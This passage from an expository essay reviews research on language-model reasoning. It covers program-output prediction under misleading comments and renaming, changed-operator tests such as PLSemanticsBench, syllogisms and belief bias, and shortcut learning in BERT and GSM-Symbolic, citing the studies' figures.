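Lam and colleagues also inserted comments that falsely described the code. These comments can't change the correct answer, but they lowered direct-answer scores by 13.5 points on average. Explicitly telling the models to ignore comments barely helped. On the programs written by people, GPT-4o scored 64.5% without the false comments, 45.7% with them, and 45.9% with both the comments and the instruction. Across the main kinds of change, models lost an average of 23.2% of their original score when answering directly and 13.8% when using a chain of thought.

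Reasoning models did much better on the structural changes. Together, renaming, convoluted conditions and useless code lowered the scores of o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B by less than two points. The models were more vulnerable to comments in which Lam and colleagues placed plausible but false hints about the output. On the programs written by people, o3-mini at high reasoning effort answered every question correctly without the hints but scored 28 points lower with them. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point. QwQ-32B lost about one, but on four questions it wrote more than 32,000 tokens while trying to reconcile the hint with the code.

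o3-mini was asked what the code does, and it could work that out when it wasn't given a false hint. One could defend it for following the hint, since programmers often trust comments, and sensibly so. But someone relying on a model to check an argument would want it to stick to a correct derivation even when the surrounding text contradicts it.

Newer models have largely overcome these problems when they reason before answering. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied similar changes to problems collected from two programming sites. GPT-5 started at 99.5% and lost nothing on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro started at 100% and lost 1%. Models that answered directly lost between 7% and 31% of their original scores. However, misleading comments still lowered the score of Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model, by 27.6%.

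Results on other tasks are similarly mixed:

- **Termination.** In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), models had to judge whether a program would ever stop running. Replacing the names of functions and variables with anonymous ones did not affect their performance.
- **Large projects.** Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoReasoner*, asked seven models to predict outputs that depend on several files of a real project. All seven did worse when the researchers rewrote the inputs and outputs, which they attribute partly to memorisation. That is plausible for public projects, although the rewritten questions may also have been harder.
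- **Equivalence.** In *SCRBench* (2026), models judged whether two programs do the same thing. Strong models were nearly perfect, while weaker ones tended to do worse as the number of rewrites grew, and some of them favoured one answer. A correct yes or no doesn't show that a model knows what each change does, so a further task is to find the change that altered the program's meaning.

### Longer runs

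CRUXEval's functions finish quickly, but a model that understands a loop may still be unable to follow hundreds of repetitions. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) tests this on 371 programs, most of them solutions to contest problems. Each question has two versions, one with a shorter run of the program and one with a longer run. In one case, the inputs are 5 and 1,002 characters long, and the program loops once per character.

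With high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.0% of the outputs right for the shorter runs and 77.0% for the longer ones. When it had to give the values of certain variables partway through the longer run, it got 65.5% right. Across seven combinations of model and reasoning setting, the study made 2,397 comparisons between shorter and longer runs of Python programs. The answer changed from right to wrong on the longer run in 528 of them, and from wrong to right in 147.

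These failures are weaker evidence against reasoning than a failure on a renamed variable would be, because a person who knows exactly what a loop does could easily lose track over a thousand repetitions. The longer inputs also lead to different branches and values, so the study can't isolate the effect of length. The cause of the error may not matter much to someone who needs the right answer.

### What a pass rules out

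The best explanation for Gemini 3 Pro's results is that it has a fairly general method for working out what short Python functions do. It did not get its score on the new inputs by recalling published answers, and its results on the renamed and restructured functions show that it wasn't relying much on familiar names or layouts. From what the sceptics discussed earlier say, one would expect less of a system that only reproduces the form of its training text.

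A model could pass this test either by applying whatever rules are in force or by relying on strong habits learned from Python. Both methods would give the same answers, because the new inputs were close to the old ones and every function was in ordinary Python, where `+` adds numbers and `if` has its usual meaning. Telling the two methods apart requires changing the rules, for instance by redefining an operator.

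Predicting a program's output is also only one kind of inference, so testing it doesn't show whether a model makes mistakes in other kinds. A model that predicts outputs perfectly could still affirm the consequent, for instance by concluding from an output of 8 that the list was `[1, 5, 3]` when it might have been `[8]`.

Passing these tests also does not show that training on code produced the ability, because the experiments have no comparison model trained without code. Other parts of training clearly matter. In the October 2026 study, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% over all the questions with high reasoning effort and 25.2% with minimal effort. The code in its training was not enough for it to predict most outputs without working through the steps.

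*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* also cites an ablation with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model. Adding execution traces, which are step-by-step records of running Python programs, to the training data raised the model's CRUXEval score for predicting outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%, so much of this skill came from the traces. After further fine-tuning, the traces made almost no difference to how well the model fixed bugs in real software (18.4% with them and 18.6% without). Even a large gain in predicting what programs do may therefore not improve other work with code.

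## Testing with changed rules

A tester can check whether a model is applying the rules by keeping the symbols, changing what they mean and giving the model the new meanings. If the answer doesn't change when it should, the model is probably relying on an association it learned in training, such as that `+` means addition.

### One program under two sets of rules

The new meanings have to be exact, and computer scientists already write exact meanings as an operational semantics, which describes a language by rules for single steps of execution. For example, when `+` stands between two numbers, one rule replaces the whole expression with their sum. Other rules cover looking up a variable, storing a value and choosing a branch. To run a program, you apply the rules one after another until no steps remain.

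Here is a short program:

```c
x = 6 + 2;
if (x > 3) { y = 1; } else { y = 0; }
```

Under the ordinary rules, `6 + 2` becomes 8, so x is 8. Since 8 is greater than 3, the first branch runs and y is 1.

Now suppose that plus and minus swap meanings, as do greater-than and less-than. Under the new rules, `6 + 2` means 6 minus 2, so x is 4. The condition `x > 3` holds only if x is less than 3. Since 4 is not less than 3, the second branch runs and y is 0.

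The program has the same text and takes the same number of steps under both sets of rules, and 6 − 2 is no harder than 6 + 2. If a model gets the ordinary version right but the version with + and − exchanged wrong, the difficulty of the arithmetic can't be the reason.

### Swapped names in Python

An early version of this test used Python's ability to reassign the names of built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, the name `len` refers to the function that prints and `print` to the one that measures length. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, took 1,000 functions from GitHub and put a swap line like this above each one. They then prepared two versions of each function's body: a correct one, with the two names exchanged to match the swap line, and an incorrect one, which was the original code. They compared the probabilities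 that each model assigned to the two versions.

Every model tested this way gave the incorrect version the higher probability in every case, so accuracy was zero. In two families of text models, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, the larger models were more confident in the wrong answer.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on associations between words that usually give the right result. In ordinary Python, `print(len(x))` is common, while `len(print(x))` almost never appears. A larger model has generally learned such patterns more thoroughly, so one odd line at the top of the prompt is less likely to override them.

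Training on code did not solve the problem. The CodeGen models, which Salesforce trained for programming, did about equally badly at every size. The versions with extra training on Python did worse than those without it, perhaps because the extra training strengthened the habit.

Comparing probabilities is a harsh test because nobody told the models to apply the swap line. Someone guessing how a file on GitHub continues might well assume that the line was a mistake and the rest of the code was normal. But the researchers also showed chat models both versions and asked which was correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time and Anthropic's Claude models 10% to 18%, while random guessing would be right about half the time. Scores so far below chance indicate a systematic preference for the familiar version.

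Models of that period could override a learned convention when the task was short enough. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) describes an informal demonstration with two examples, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, followed by the question 8 − 3. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 11, treating the minus sign as a plus, while GPT-3.5 answered 5.

### PLSemanticsBench

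*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces a much more thorough test called PLSemanticsBench. The test uses a small C-like language. Along with each program, the model gets a complete set of rules for the language, written in one of two notations. The small-step version has 78 rules, each covering a tiny step, while the K version has 36 rules that each cover more.

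The researchers changed the rules in two ways:

- **Swapped operators.** Plus and minus exchange meanings, as do times and divide, less-than and greater-than, equal and not-equal, and the logical "and" and "or". Keywords such as `while` and `break` keep their meanings.
- **Unfamiliar symbols.** Letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords. The rules define what each letter does.

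There are three sets of programs:

| Source | Programs | Median lines | Median steps when run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted by hand from solutions to coding problems | 162 | 19 | 20 |
| Translated by a language model from contest solutions | 165 | 106 | 180 |
| Generated by a fuzzer | 165 | 794 | 190 |

A fuzzer produces random programs, normally for testing compilers. The programs have no purpose of their own and are full of lines such as `T = ((((3 + K) + 1) - 3) + (8 / 8));`.

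The benchmark has three tasks. In the state task, the model predicts the final value of every variable. In the rule task, it lists, in order, the rules needed to run a single statement. The researchers chose statements that require almost no tracking of variables. In the trace task, the model lists every rule applied in the whole run and the values of the variables after each one. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right.

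Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked that the models could read the notation. They gave each model a rule and asked it to choose the right description from five, then gave it a description and asked it to choose the right rule. Most models were nearly perfect, even with the changed rules. GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 80% to 90% on one version, mostly because they confused neighbouring rules, such as the rule for simplifying one side of an addition and the rule for computing the sum. Choosing a description is easier than applying dozens of rules in sequence, but the check makes it unlikely that the models failed because they couldn't read the rules.

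This table gives some results for the state task on the short, hand-adapted programs. Each cell shows the percentage correct with the K notation, then with the small-step notation.

| Model | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 26 / 24 | 6 / 6 | 8 / 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, chain of thought | 78 / 65 | 2 / 3 | 38 / 27 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, chain of thought | 77 / 69 | 8 / 3 | 56 / 33 |
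| QwQ 32B | 98 / 98 | 71 / 7 | 82 / 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 100 | 41 / 63 | 84 / 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 / 100 | 79 / 79 | 94 / 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 100 |

With a chain of thought and the K notation, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 78% to 2% when the operators were swapped. Its score under the ordinary rules alone would have been very misleading about how it got its answers. Qwen2.5-Coder, a model built for programming, did hardly any better.

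Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and 98% with swapped operators, which it could not have done by applying the operators' usual meanings. It may have translated the program back into ordinary symbols and then run it in the usual way, but that would still require using the rules it was given.

On the generated programs, which were the most complex, the model scored 69% under the ordinary rules, but with swapped operators it scored only 26% in the K notation and 39% in the small-step notation. The number of steps can't be the main reason, because the translated programs run for nearly as many steps and the model's score on those fell only from 94% to 85% and 87%. The generated programs contain much more code, with more operators per line. Each operator is another chance for the model to apply the ordinary meaning by mistake, and one mistake can make the final state wrong.

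On the rule task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 90% in every condition. But o3-mini's score fell from 93% to 65% with swapped operators in the K notation, so changed meanings can lower a model's score even when the task requires keeping track of very little.

The trace task was by far the hardest. Only four of the 11 models got any traces completely right. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 35%, both with swapped operators and with unfamiliar symbols. It scored 32% under the ordinary rules, so the changed meanings can't explain its low scores. Long answers are hard to get right when there is no partial credit. If a trace has 60 entries and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, the whole trace will be right only about 30% of the time. The result is still a warning to anyone who needs every step of a long derivation to be correct.

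### Why swapped operators are harder than unfamiliar symbols

A model has to use the given rule for an unfamiliar symbol, because the symbol has no ordinary meaning. If the rule redefines the plus sign instead, the model can add as usual and get a plausible number with no error message. It has to resist the ordinary meaning every time it meets an operator, much as someone judging an argument has to resist accepting it because the conclusion sounds true.

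*MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with simple arithmetic. In one condition, operators swapped meanings, so that `+` might mean multiplication. In the other, letters replaced the operators, so that `5 + 4` became `5 A 4`. The models had to work out the meanings from examples. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 96% right with letters and 29% with swapped operators. With 512 examples, it got almost 100% right with letters but still only about 45% with swapped operators. Both conditions require the model to connect symbols with operations, so the operators' usual meanings are the most likely cause of the difference.

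More training on formal material may make the problem worse. O'Brien and colleagues also compared two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on nine kinds of altered arithmetic. Given eight examples, the general model got 29% right and the version specialised for mathematics got 25%. A model that did ordinary arithmetic would have scored about 20%, because the altered rules sometimes give the ordinary answer. The difference between the two models is small, but it is in the same direction as the result for the CodeGen models with extra Python training.

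Unfamiliar symbols still hurt performance, and GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 78% to 38%. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested whether tokenization could explain the drop, since a tokenizer splits rare letters into several tokens, which makes the prompt longer and harder to process. They used symbols that each take up a single token, and GPT-4o-mini did no better.

### Predicting whether a program is valid

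Predicting states and traces takes a lot of bookkeeping, so a model might fail even if it can apply the rules. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a task with a much shorter answer. The model gets a program and the rules, and predicts whether the program will run without an error. If it won't, the model also has to identify the rule that describes the error.

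The researchers took 491 programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty copies of each. The faults were a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a modulo by zero, and use of an undeclared variable. They tested only open models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

On the hand-adapted programs, the best models were almost perfect under the ordinary rules. Across all the models, the median drop was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 points with unfamiliar symbols. In PLSemanticsBench, the drop was larger with swapped operators.

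The choice of faults probably explains the reversal. Unfamiliar symbols disguise `break` and `continue`, two faults that the models had particular trouble with. Swapping leaves both words unchanged, along with the remainder sign and the variable names, and disguises only division by zero. Because the multiplication and division signs exchange meanings, dividing 3045 by zero is written `3045 * 0`, which is harmless in ordinary arithmetic.

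A model that ignored the swap could therefore miss every division by zero, get the rest right, and score about 83%, because the valid programs and the five kinds of faulty program are equally common. No model scored above 81% on the hand-adapted programs with swapped operators. A model could score in the high 70s, which looks like fairly good rule-following, without using the new meanings at all. Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero fell with swapped operators, as we would expect if models were ignoring the swap.

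DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's accuracy depended heavily on the task. With swapped operators, it scored 77% and 71% on validity in the two notations. In PLSemanticsBench, it predicted the final state correctly for only 21% and 3% of the same kind of program.

Some of the errors in the validity study were clerical. For one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified a remainder after division by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, so its answer counted as wrong.

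### What a wrong answer can mean

A model may fail with changed rules because its prior was too strong, because it lost track of the variables, or because it reasonably misunderstood what the tester wanted. An accuracy score can't distinguish these, but the wrong answers themselves often can. In the short program with `6 + 2`, for example, the final values show which meanings the model used:

| Model's answer | Likely explanation |
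|---|---|
| x = 4, y = 0 | It used both new meanings (correct) |
| x = 8, y = 1 | It used both ordinary meanings |
| x = 4, y = 1 | It used the new meaning of `+` and the ordinary meaning of `>` |
| x = 8, y = 0 | It used the ordinary meaning of `+` and the new meaning of `>` |
| x = 5, y = 0 | It made a slip in the arithmetic |

A tester who checked only y would mark the answer x = 8, y = 0 as correct. Tests also work better with numbers for which the ordinary and new meanings give different results. If `+` means multiplication, `2 + 2` is still 4, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model applied the new rule.

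O'Brien and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a reversion if it was correct in ordinary arithmetic, and as a novel error if it was wrong under both the old and the new rules. As Qwen2.5 72B saw more examples, its reversions generally became rarer and its novel errors more common. It had begun to apply the new rules, but with mistakes. When the rule was to convert the result to another number base, the model got only 44% right even when told the base. That failure probably has more to do with the difficulty of the conversion than with a prior favoring ordinary arithmetic.

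This method works less well for long programs. If a model reverts to the ordinary meaning once in a hundred operations, its final values may match neither set of rules. The tester then has to read through the model's written steps to find the first error.

The scores in PLSemanticsBench provide some evidence about the cause. With the K notation, a chain of thought raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 26% to 78% under the ordinary rules but lowered it from 6% to 2% when the operators were swapped. If the main problem had been losing track of the variables, writing out the steps should have helped in both cases. The steps seem mainly to have helped the model carry out the wrong rules more accurately.

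Losing track better explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 69% on the generated programs before any rule had changed. Thimmaiah and colleagues found that, under the ordinary rules, models tended to fail on generated programs that assigned values to variables many times. The swap must have contributed to the further fall to 26% or 39%, though the two problems may make each other worse, since a model that keeps consulting the rules has more to keep track of.

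The instructions in some studies may well have been ambiguous. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, gave three models 30 short problems about logic and circuits, some of which redefined a familiar term. One described a NAND gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. A real NAND gate outputs 0 in that case, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the description and used the standard definition. The researchers counted this as a failure to follow the definition, but a careful engineer might also have suspected a misprint.

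A clearer failure came from a problem that redefined AB, which normally means "A and B", as "A or B". The task was to simplify AB + A′B, where + means "or" and A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, the expression is always true, because either A or A′ must be true. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, which is correct only under the usual meaning.

PLSemanticsBench's instructions leave much less room for misunderstanding. The prompt includes an instruction to use only the supplied rules, along with the sentence "Assume all the rules in the semantics I give are correct." It also includes a worked example with whichever symbol currently stands for addition, so when the operators are swapped, the example should show that `10 - 23` is 33. Several models did well with these instructions.

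A strong prior is therefore the best explanation for most of the failures on short programs, but it isn't the only factor. With swapped operators, QwQ 32B got 71% right in the K notation and 7% in the small-step notation, although the programs and the swap were the same. The model could use the new meanings, but whether it did depended heavily on how the rules were written.

People would make mistakes on these tests too. Anyone who has used `+` for addition since childhood would probably misread it at some point in a 794-line program where it means subtraction. Without human results for comparison, the scores on the generated programs can't show that models are worse than people at following changed rules.

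### Newer models

In the study by Thota and colleagues, the three models got between 71% and 86% of the redefinition problems right. These scores are consistent with a set of only seven problems. If so, one more mistake would lower a score by 14 points. GPT-5 did about as well in O'Brien and colleagues' larger test, getting 84% right when the prompt stated the altered rule and gave no examples.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on writing programs in five deliberately strange languages. One of these, Whitespace, ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. The models got full documentation for each language. The best of them solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of the strange languages, even when it could see the interpreter's error messages and try again.

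This shows that knowing an algorithm and having a language's rules may not be enough to write a program in that language. But it is poor evidence about priors, because these languages, besides giving familiar symbols new meanings, are extremely awkward for both people and models to write in. The limit of 32,000 tokens per response may have lowered the scores further by cutting some reasoning short.

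PLSemanticsBench always makes the same swaps, so a model could learn from published examples that `+` means subtraction in this test. This weakness will matter more as models improve. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (October 2026) avoids it by giving each word problem from GSM8K its own definitions of the four arithmetic operators. In one problem, `a + b` might mean the ordinary sum minus 2, so `6 + 2` is 6.

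*Code over Words* (2026) takes another approach. The model translates the current rules of a simulated world into a Python program, and a separate planner uses that program to choose actions. The training data pairs identical scenes with contradictory rules, so the model has to write different code for the same scene. If the code is correct, the planner can't apply an old meaning, but the planner's success doesn't show that the model could have followed the rules by itself.

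There appear to be no published PLSemanticsBench results for the leading models of late 2026. Testing them on short programs would reveal little, since Gemini 2.5 Pro already made almost no mistakes on those. The generated programs with swapped operators would be a much more informative test, especially if researchers also counted how many wrong answers matched the operators' ordinary meanings.

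## Testing deduction in ordinary language

If training on code gives a model a general grasp of logic, the model should also be able to judge arguments that contain no code. Researchers usually test this by giving the model premises in ordinary sentences and asking whether a conclusion must be true if the premises are.

### One syllogism in three forms

A syllogism draws a conclusion about two categories from two premises, each linking one of the categories to a third. The table shows a valid form and an invalid one, each with three kinds of content. The examples with real words come from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025).

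| Content | Valid: all A are B; all C are A; so all C are B | Invalid: all A are B; all C are B; so all C are A |
|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusion | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. |
| Unbelievable conclusion | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |
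| Invented words | All blargs are zimons. All glorps are blargs. So all glorps are zimons. | All blargs are zimons. All glorps are zimons. So all glorps are blargs. |

In the valid form, every C is an A and every A is a B, so every C must be a B. In the invalid form, every A and every C is a B, but A and C may not overlap at all, as with insects and mice. The invalid form is affirming the consequent again, applied to categories.

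A model that simply accepted believable conclusions would be right about the robins and the mice but wrong about the whales and the roses. Invented words, such as "glorps", remove the influence of prior beliefs and make it unlikely that the exact problem appeared in the training data.

These problems are easy to make. A program picks an argument form, fills in the words and works out the right answer from the rules of the logic. It can also add premises such as "all zimons are trabs", so that reaching the conclusion takes more steps.

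### Results for recent models

Good models now make few mistakes in simple deduction. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested four open reasoning models on ten kinds of inference. The models were nearly perfect on valid inferences that people also accept, such as modus ponens. They also reliably rejected obvious mistakes, such as inferring "it is raining and it is cold" from "it is raining".

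Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 40 syllogisms, each in four versions: the original, one with invented words, one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 99.6% right and gave the same answer on all four versions 99% of the time. Three other models scored at least 99%, while the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 52%, about the same as guessing.

They also measured belief bias, which is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Their score is a model's accuracy when validity and believability agree minus its accuracy when they conflict. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two accuracies were 100% and 98.6%, so belief had almost no effect. For Llama 3.2 3B, they were 82% and 35%, which looks like a very large bias.

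The score is misleading for weak models, though, because it counts conclusions with invented words as unbelievable. The test therefore has 64 invalid arguments with "unbelievable" conclusions and only 18 valid ones with believable conclusions. A program that always answered "invalid" would get 78% right when validity and believability agreed and 26% when they conflicted. That would give it a "bias" of 52 points even though it ignored the content of the arguments. Llama 3.2 3B behaved much like that program. It accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, and its verdict was the same for real and invented words 92% of the time.

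A high score on syllogisms also requires less than one might think. Each of the three statements has one of four types ("all", "no", "some" or "some … not"), and the categories can be arranged in four ways, which gives 256 forms. Traditional logic counts 24 of them as valid. SemEval, an annual competition for language researchers, included a syllogism task in 2026. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), entries received a combined score of

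CS = Acc / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

where Acc is accuracy and CE, the content effect, measures how much accuracy depends on whether an argument is valid and whether it is plausible. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect 100 on the main subtask with a system that identified the form of each syllogism and looked it up in a table of the 24 valid ones. A language model could do the same from memory. It would then be judging form rather than content, which is what the test is meant to check, but the table would be no help with an argument that had five premises.

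The correct answers also depend on which logic the test uses. Nine of the 24 forms are valid only if the categories have members. For example, "All A are B; all C are A; so some C are B" fails in modern logic if there are no Cs. A model that had learned modern logic could lose marks for a defensible answer.

### Belief effects in earlier models and in people

Older models were much more easily swayed by content, and so are people. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave the same new problems to human participants and to several models, including GPT-3.5. One kind of problem was a syllogism like this:

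- All students read. Some people who read also write essays. So some students write essays.
- All students read. Some people who read are professors. So some students are professors.

Both arguments are invalid, because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, may not include any students. People often accept the one about essays and reject the one about professors. In a 1983 experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, participants accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. In the new experiment, people and all the models were more accurate when a valid argument had a believable conclusion or an invalid one had an unbelievable conclusion. Problems that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models.

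Another task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over the D and the 7, since a D on the back of the 7 would break it. Many people choose the 3 instead of the 7, but nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

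Lampinen and colleagues found that their human participants did no better than chance overall on this task, and that the models were generally more accurate. In an earlier study, even academic mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time. Their errors don't show that most of them can't reason, so a model's mistakes on such problems aren't enough to show that it doesn't reason.

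This doesn't make the mistakes harmless, and similar mistakes may have different causes. A model might have picked up belief bias from text written by people who have it. But in a suggestive parallel, people who took longer over the Wason task were more accurate, and models did much better on the tests of program execution when they could work through a problem before answering.

### When logic and conversation disagree

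Ozeki and colleagues were mainly interested in inferences on which formal logic and everyday judgment differ:

| Inference | Everyday judgment | Standard formal logic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 isn't 5. So if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. | No | Valid |
| You must tell the truth. So you must tell the truth or lie. | No | Valid |
| You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | Yes | Invalid |
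| It might be raining. So it might not be raining. | Yes | Invalid |

The inference about the blue car is valid because a conditional in classical logic is true whenever its "if" part is false, and 2 + 2 isn't 5.

The reasoning models almost always accepted inferences like the one about the car, which is correct in formal logic. Ozeki and colleagues count this against them because they wanted to know whether models reason as people do in daily life. However, the models didn't follow formal logic consistently, as they often accepted the inference about cake. The "everyday" labels come from the literature on logic and language, and Ozeki and colleagues haven't yet checked them against the judgments of a large group of people.

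The same caution applies to a larger study, *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, May 2026), which compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, Mary said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", but the lawn has not been mowed. The question is whether Paul got the money. Logically, the answer is open, because he might have earned it in some other way. But people usually take Mary to mean that he gets the money only if he mows the lawn, and about 88% of their answers to such items were "no", which the researchers scored as correct.

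In another item, John is not hungry, and Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven". People had to say whether there is pizza. The expected answer was "yes", since whether there is pizza doesn't depend on whether John is hungry. People gave that answer 57% of the time.

Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept closely to the logical meaning of "if" and so scored badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 11% of the items like the one about the lawn and 3% of those like the one about pizza. Eight others read every "if" as "if and only if". Llama 3.3 70B, one of these eight, scored 97% on the lawn items and 17% on the pizza items, the highest average of any model. It did so by consistently applying the fallacy "if P then Q; not P; so not Q". Ranking the models by logical accuracy would almost reverse their order by "accuracy" as the study measures it.

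People who answer "no" about the lawn are also working out what Mary meant, so they aren't necessarily being illogical. Similarly, Floridi and colleagues point out that inferring "it rained" from "if it rained, the lawn is wet" and "the lawn is wet" is a fallacy as a deduction but sensible as a guess. A test of deduction therefore has to make clear that the question is what must be true.

### Longer arguments and a statistical shortcut

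Syllogisms take one step, so Saparov and He created PrOntoQA in 2022 to test longer deductions. The model is given a chain such as "every wumpus is a tumpus; every tumpus is a yumpus; Max is a wumpus" and must decide whether a statement about Max is true. Because the sentences follow simple templates, a program can translate the model's written steps into formal logic and check each one. Saparov and He found that the best GPT-3 models of the time usually took valid steps, even with invented words. The models' main weakness was planning. When several valid steps were available, they often took one that led away from the conclusion and did not return to a correct proof.

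If researchers score only the final answers, a model can do well without making the deductions. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), each problem consists of facts ("Alice is smart"), rules ("if smart, evil") and a query ("Alice is evil"), and the model has to determine whether the query follows. The adjectives are arbitrary labels, the language never varies, and no proof takes more than six steps. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on hundreds of thousands of these problems.

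They generated the problems in two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The "labels first" method decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice, then picks facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce every possible problem, only with different frequencies, and the correct way to solve a problem is always the same. This table shows BERT's accuracy in percent:

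| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

If a model has learned to deduce, its accuracy should depend little on how the problems were chosen. Yet on six-step problems, where guessing would get about half right, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 57.3% when the test problems were chosen differently from the training problems. Training on both kinds together fixed this, but accuracy on six-step problems fell back to 55% when the problems were generated by another, slightly different method.

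The right answer can be partly predicted from features unrelated to any particular proof, such as the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so a query is more likely to follow when there are more rules. Among the "rules first" problems, the query followed in 50% of those with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80, so a model could do well on long problems just by answering "true".

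To check that BERT was using this shortcut, Zhang and colleagues built a training set in which the number of rules (up to 80) no longer predicted the answer. Accuracy on the six-step "labels first" problems rose from 57% to 68%. The rest of the gap may come from other clues, such as the number of facts or the average length of the rules. Removing many clues at once is impractical, because balancing just three would require generating at least 55 times as many problems.

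The link between more premises and more conclusions is part of logic, so it didn't come from carelessness in building the dataset. BERT was also large enough for the task. Zhang and colleagues worked out by hand a set of parameters with which it solves every one of these problems, but training didn't find them. The result is less informative about current models, which are much larger and can write out their steps. But it shows that near-perfect accuracy on new problems isn't enough to establish logical reasoning if those problems come from the same generator as the training problems.

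### Word problems with new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to school mathematics, though a re-analysis from May 2026 has weakened its best-known result. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The omelette question, for example, might become one about Priya, a four-egg omelette and six weeks. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating the steps in their training data and weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

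Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models. They accounted for versions of the same question not being independent, and found a statistically significant change in only eight models. This is not surprising, because a score of 80% on 100 original questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A drop of a few points could easily be chance.

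Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range didn't increase significantly. Allowing for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the eight models. For two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was that the models were repeating patterns from training.

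The critique shows that the original evidence was too weak to support a claim about language models in general. It doesn't show that the models reason, since a small test can miss a real drop, and eight of the 20 results were significant, far more than the one expected by chance. Długosz and colleagues also tested only older models with under 30 billion parameters.

They did not re-examine the most striking experiment in GSM-Symbolic, which added an irrelevant clause that sounds relevant. For example, if the omelette question included the detail that five of the eggs were smaller than usual, the answer would still be 7 dozen, but a model might subtract the five eggs. Clauses like this lowered the scores of every model that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, by up to 65%. Showing the models worked examples with similar distractions didn't solve the problem. This is a stability test, and the models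 of 2024 did badly on it. But people also tend to assume that a detail in a question is there for a reason.

### Puzzles that get harder

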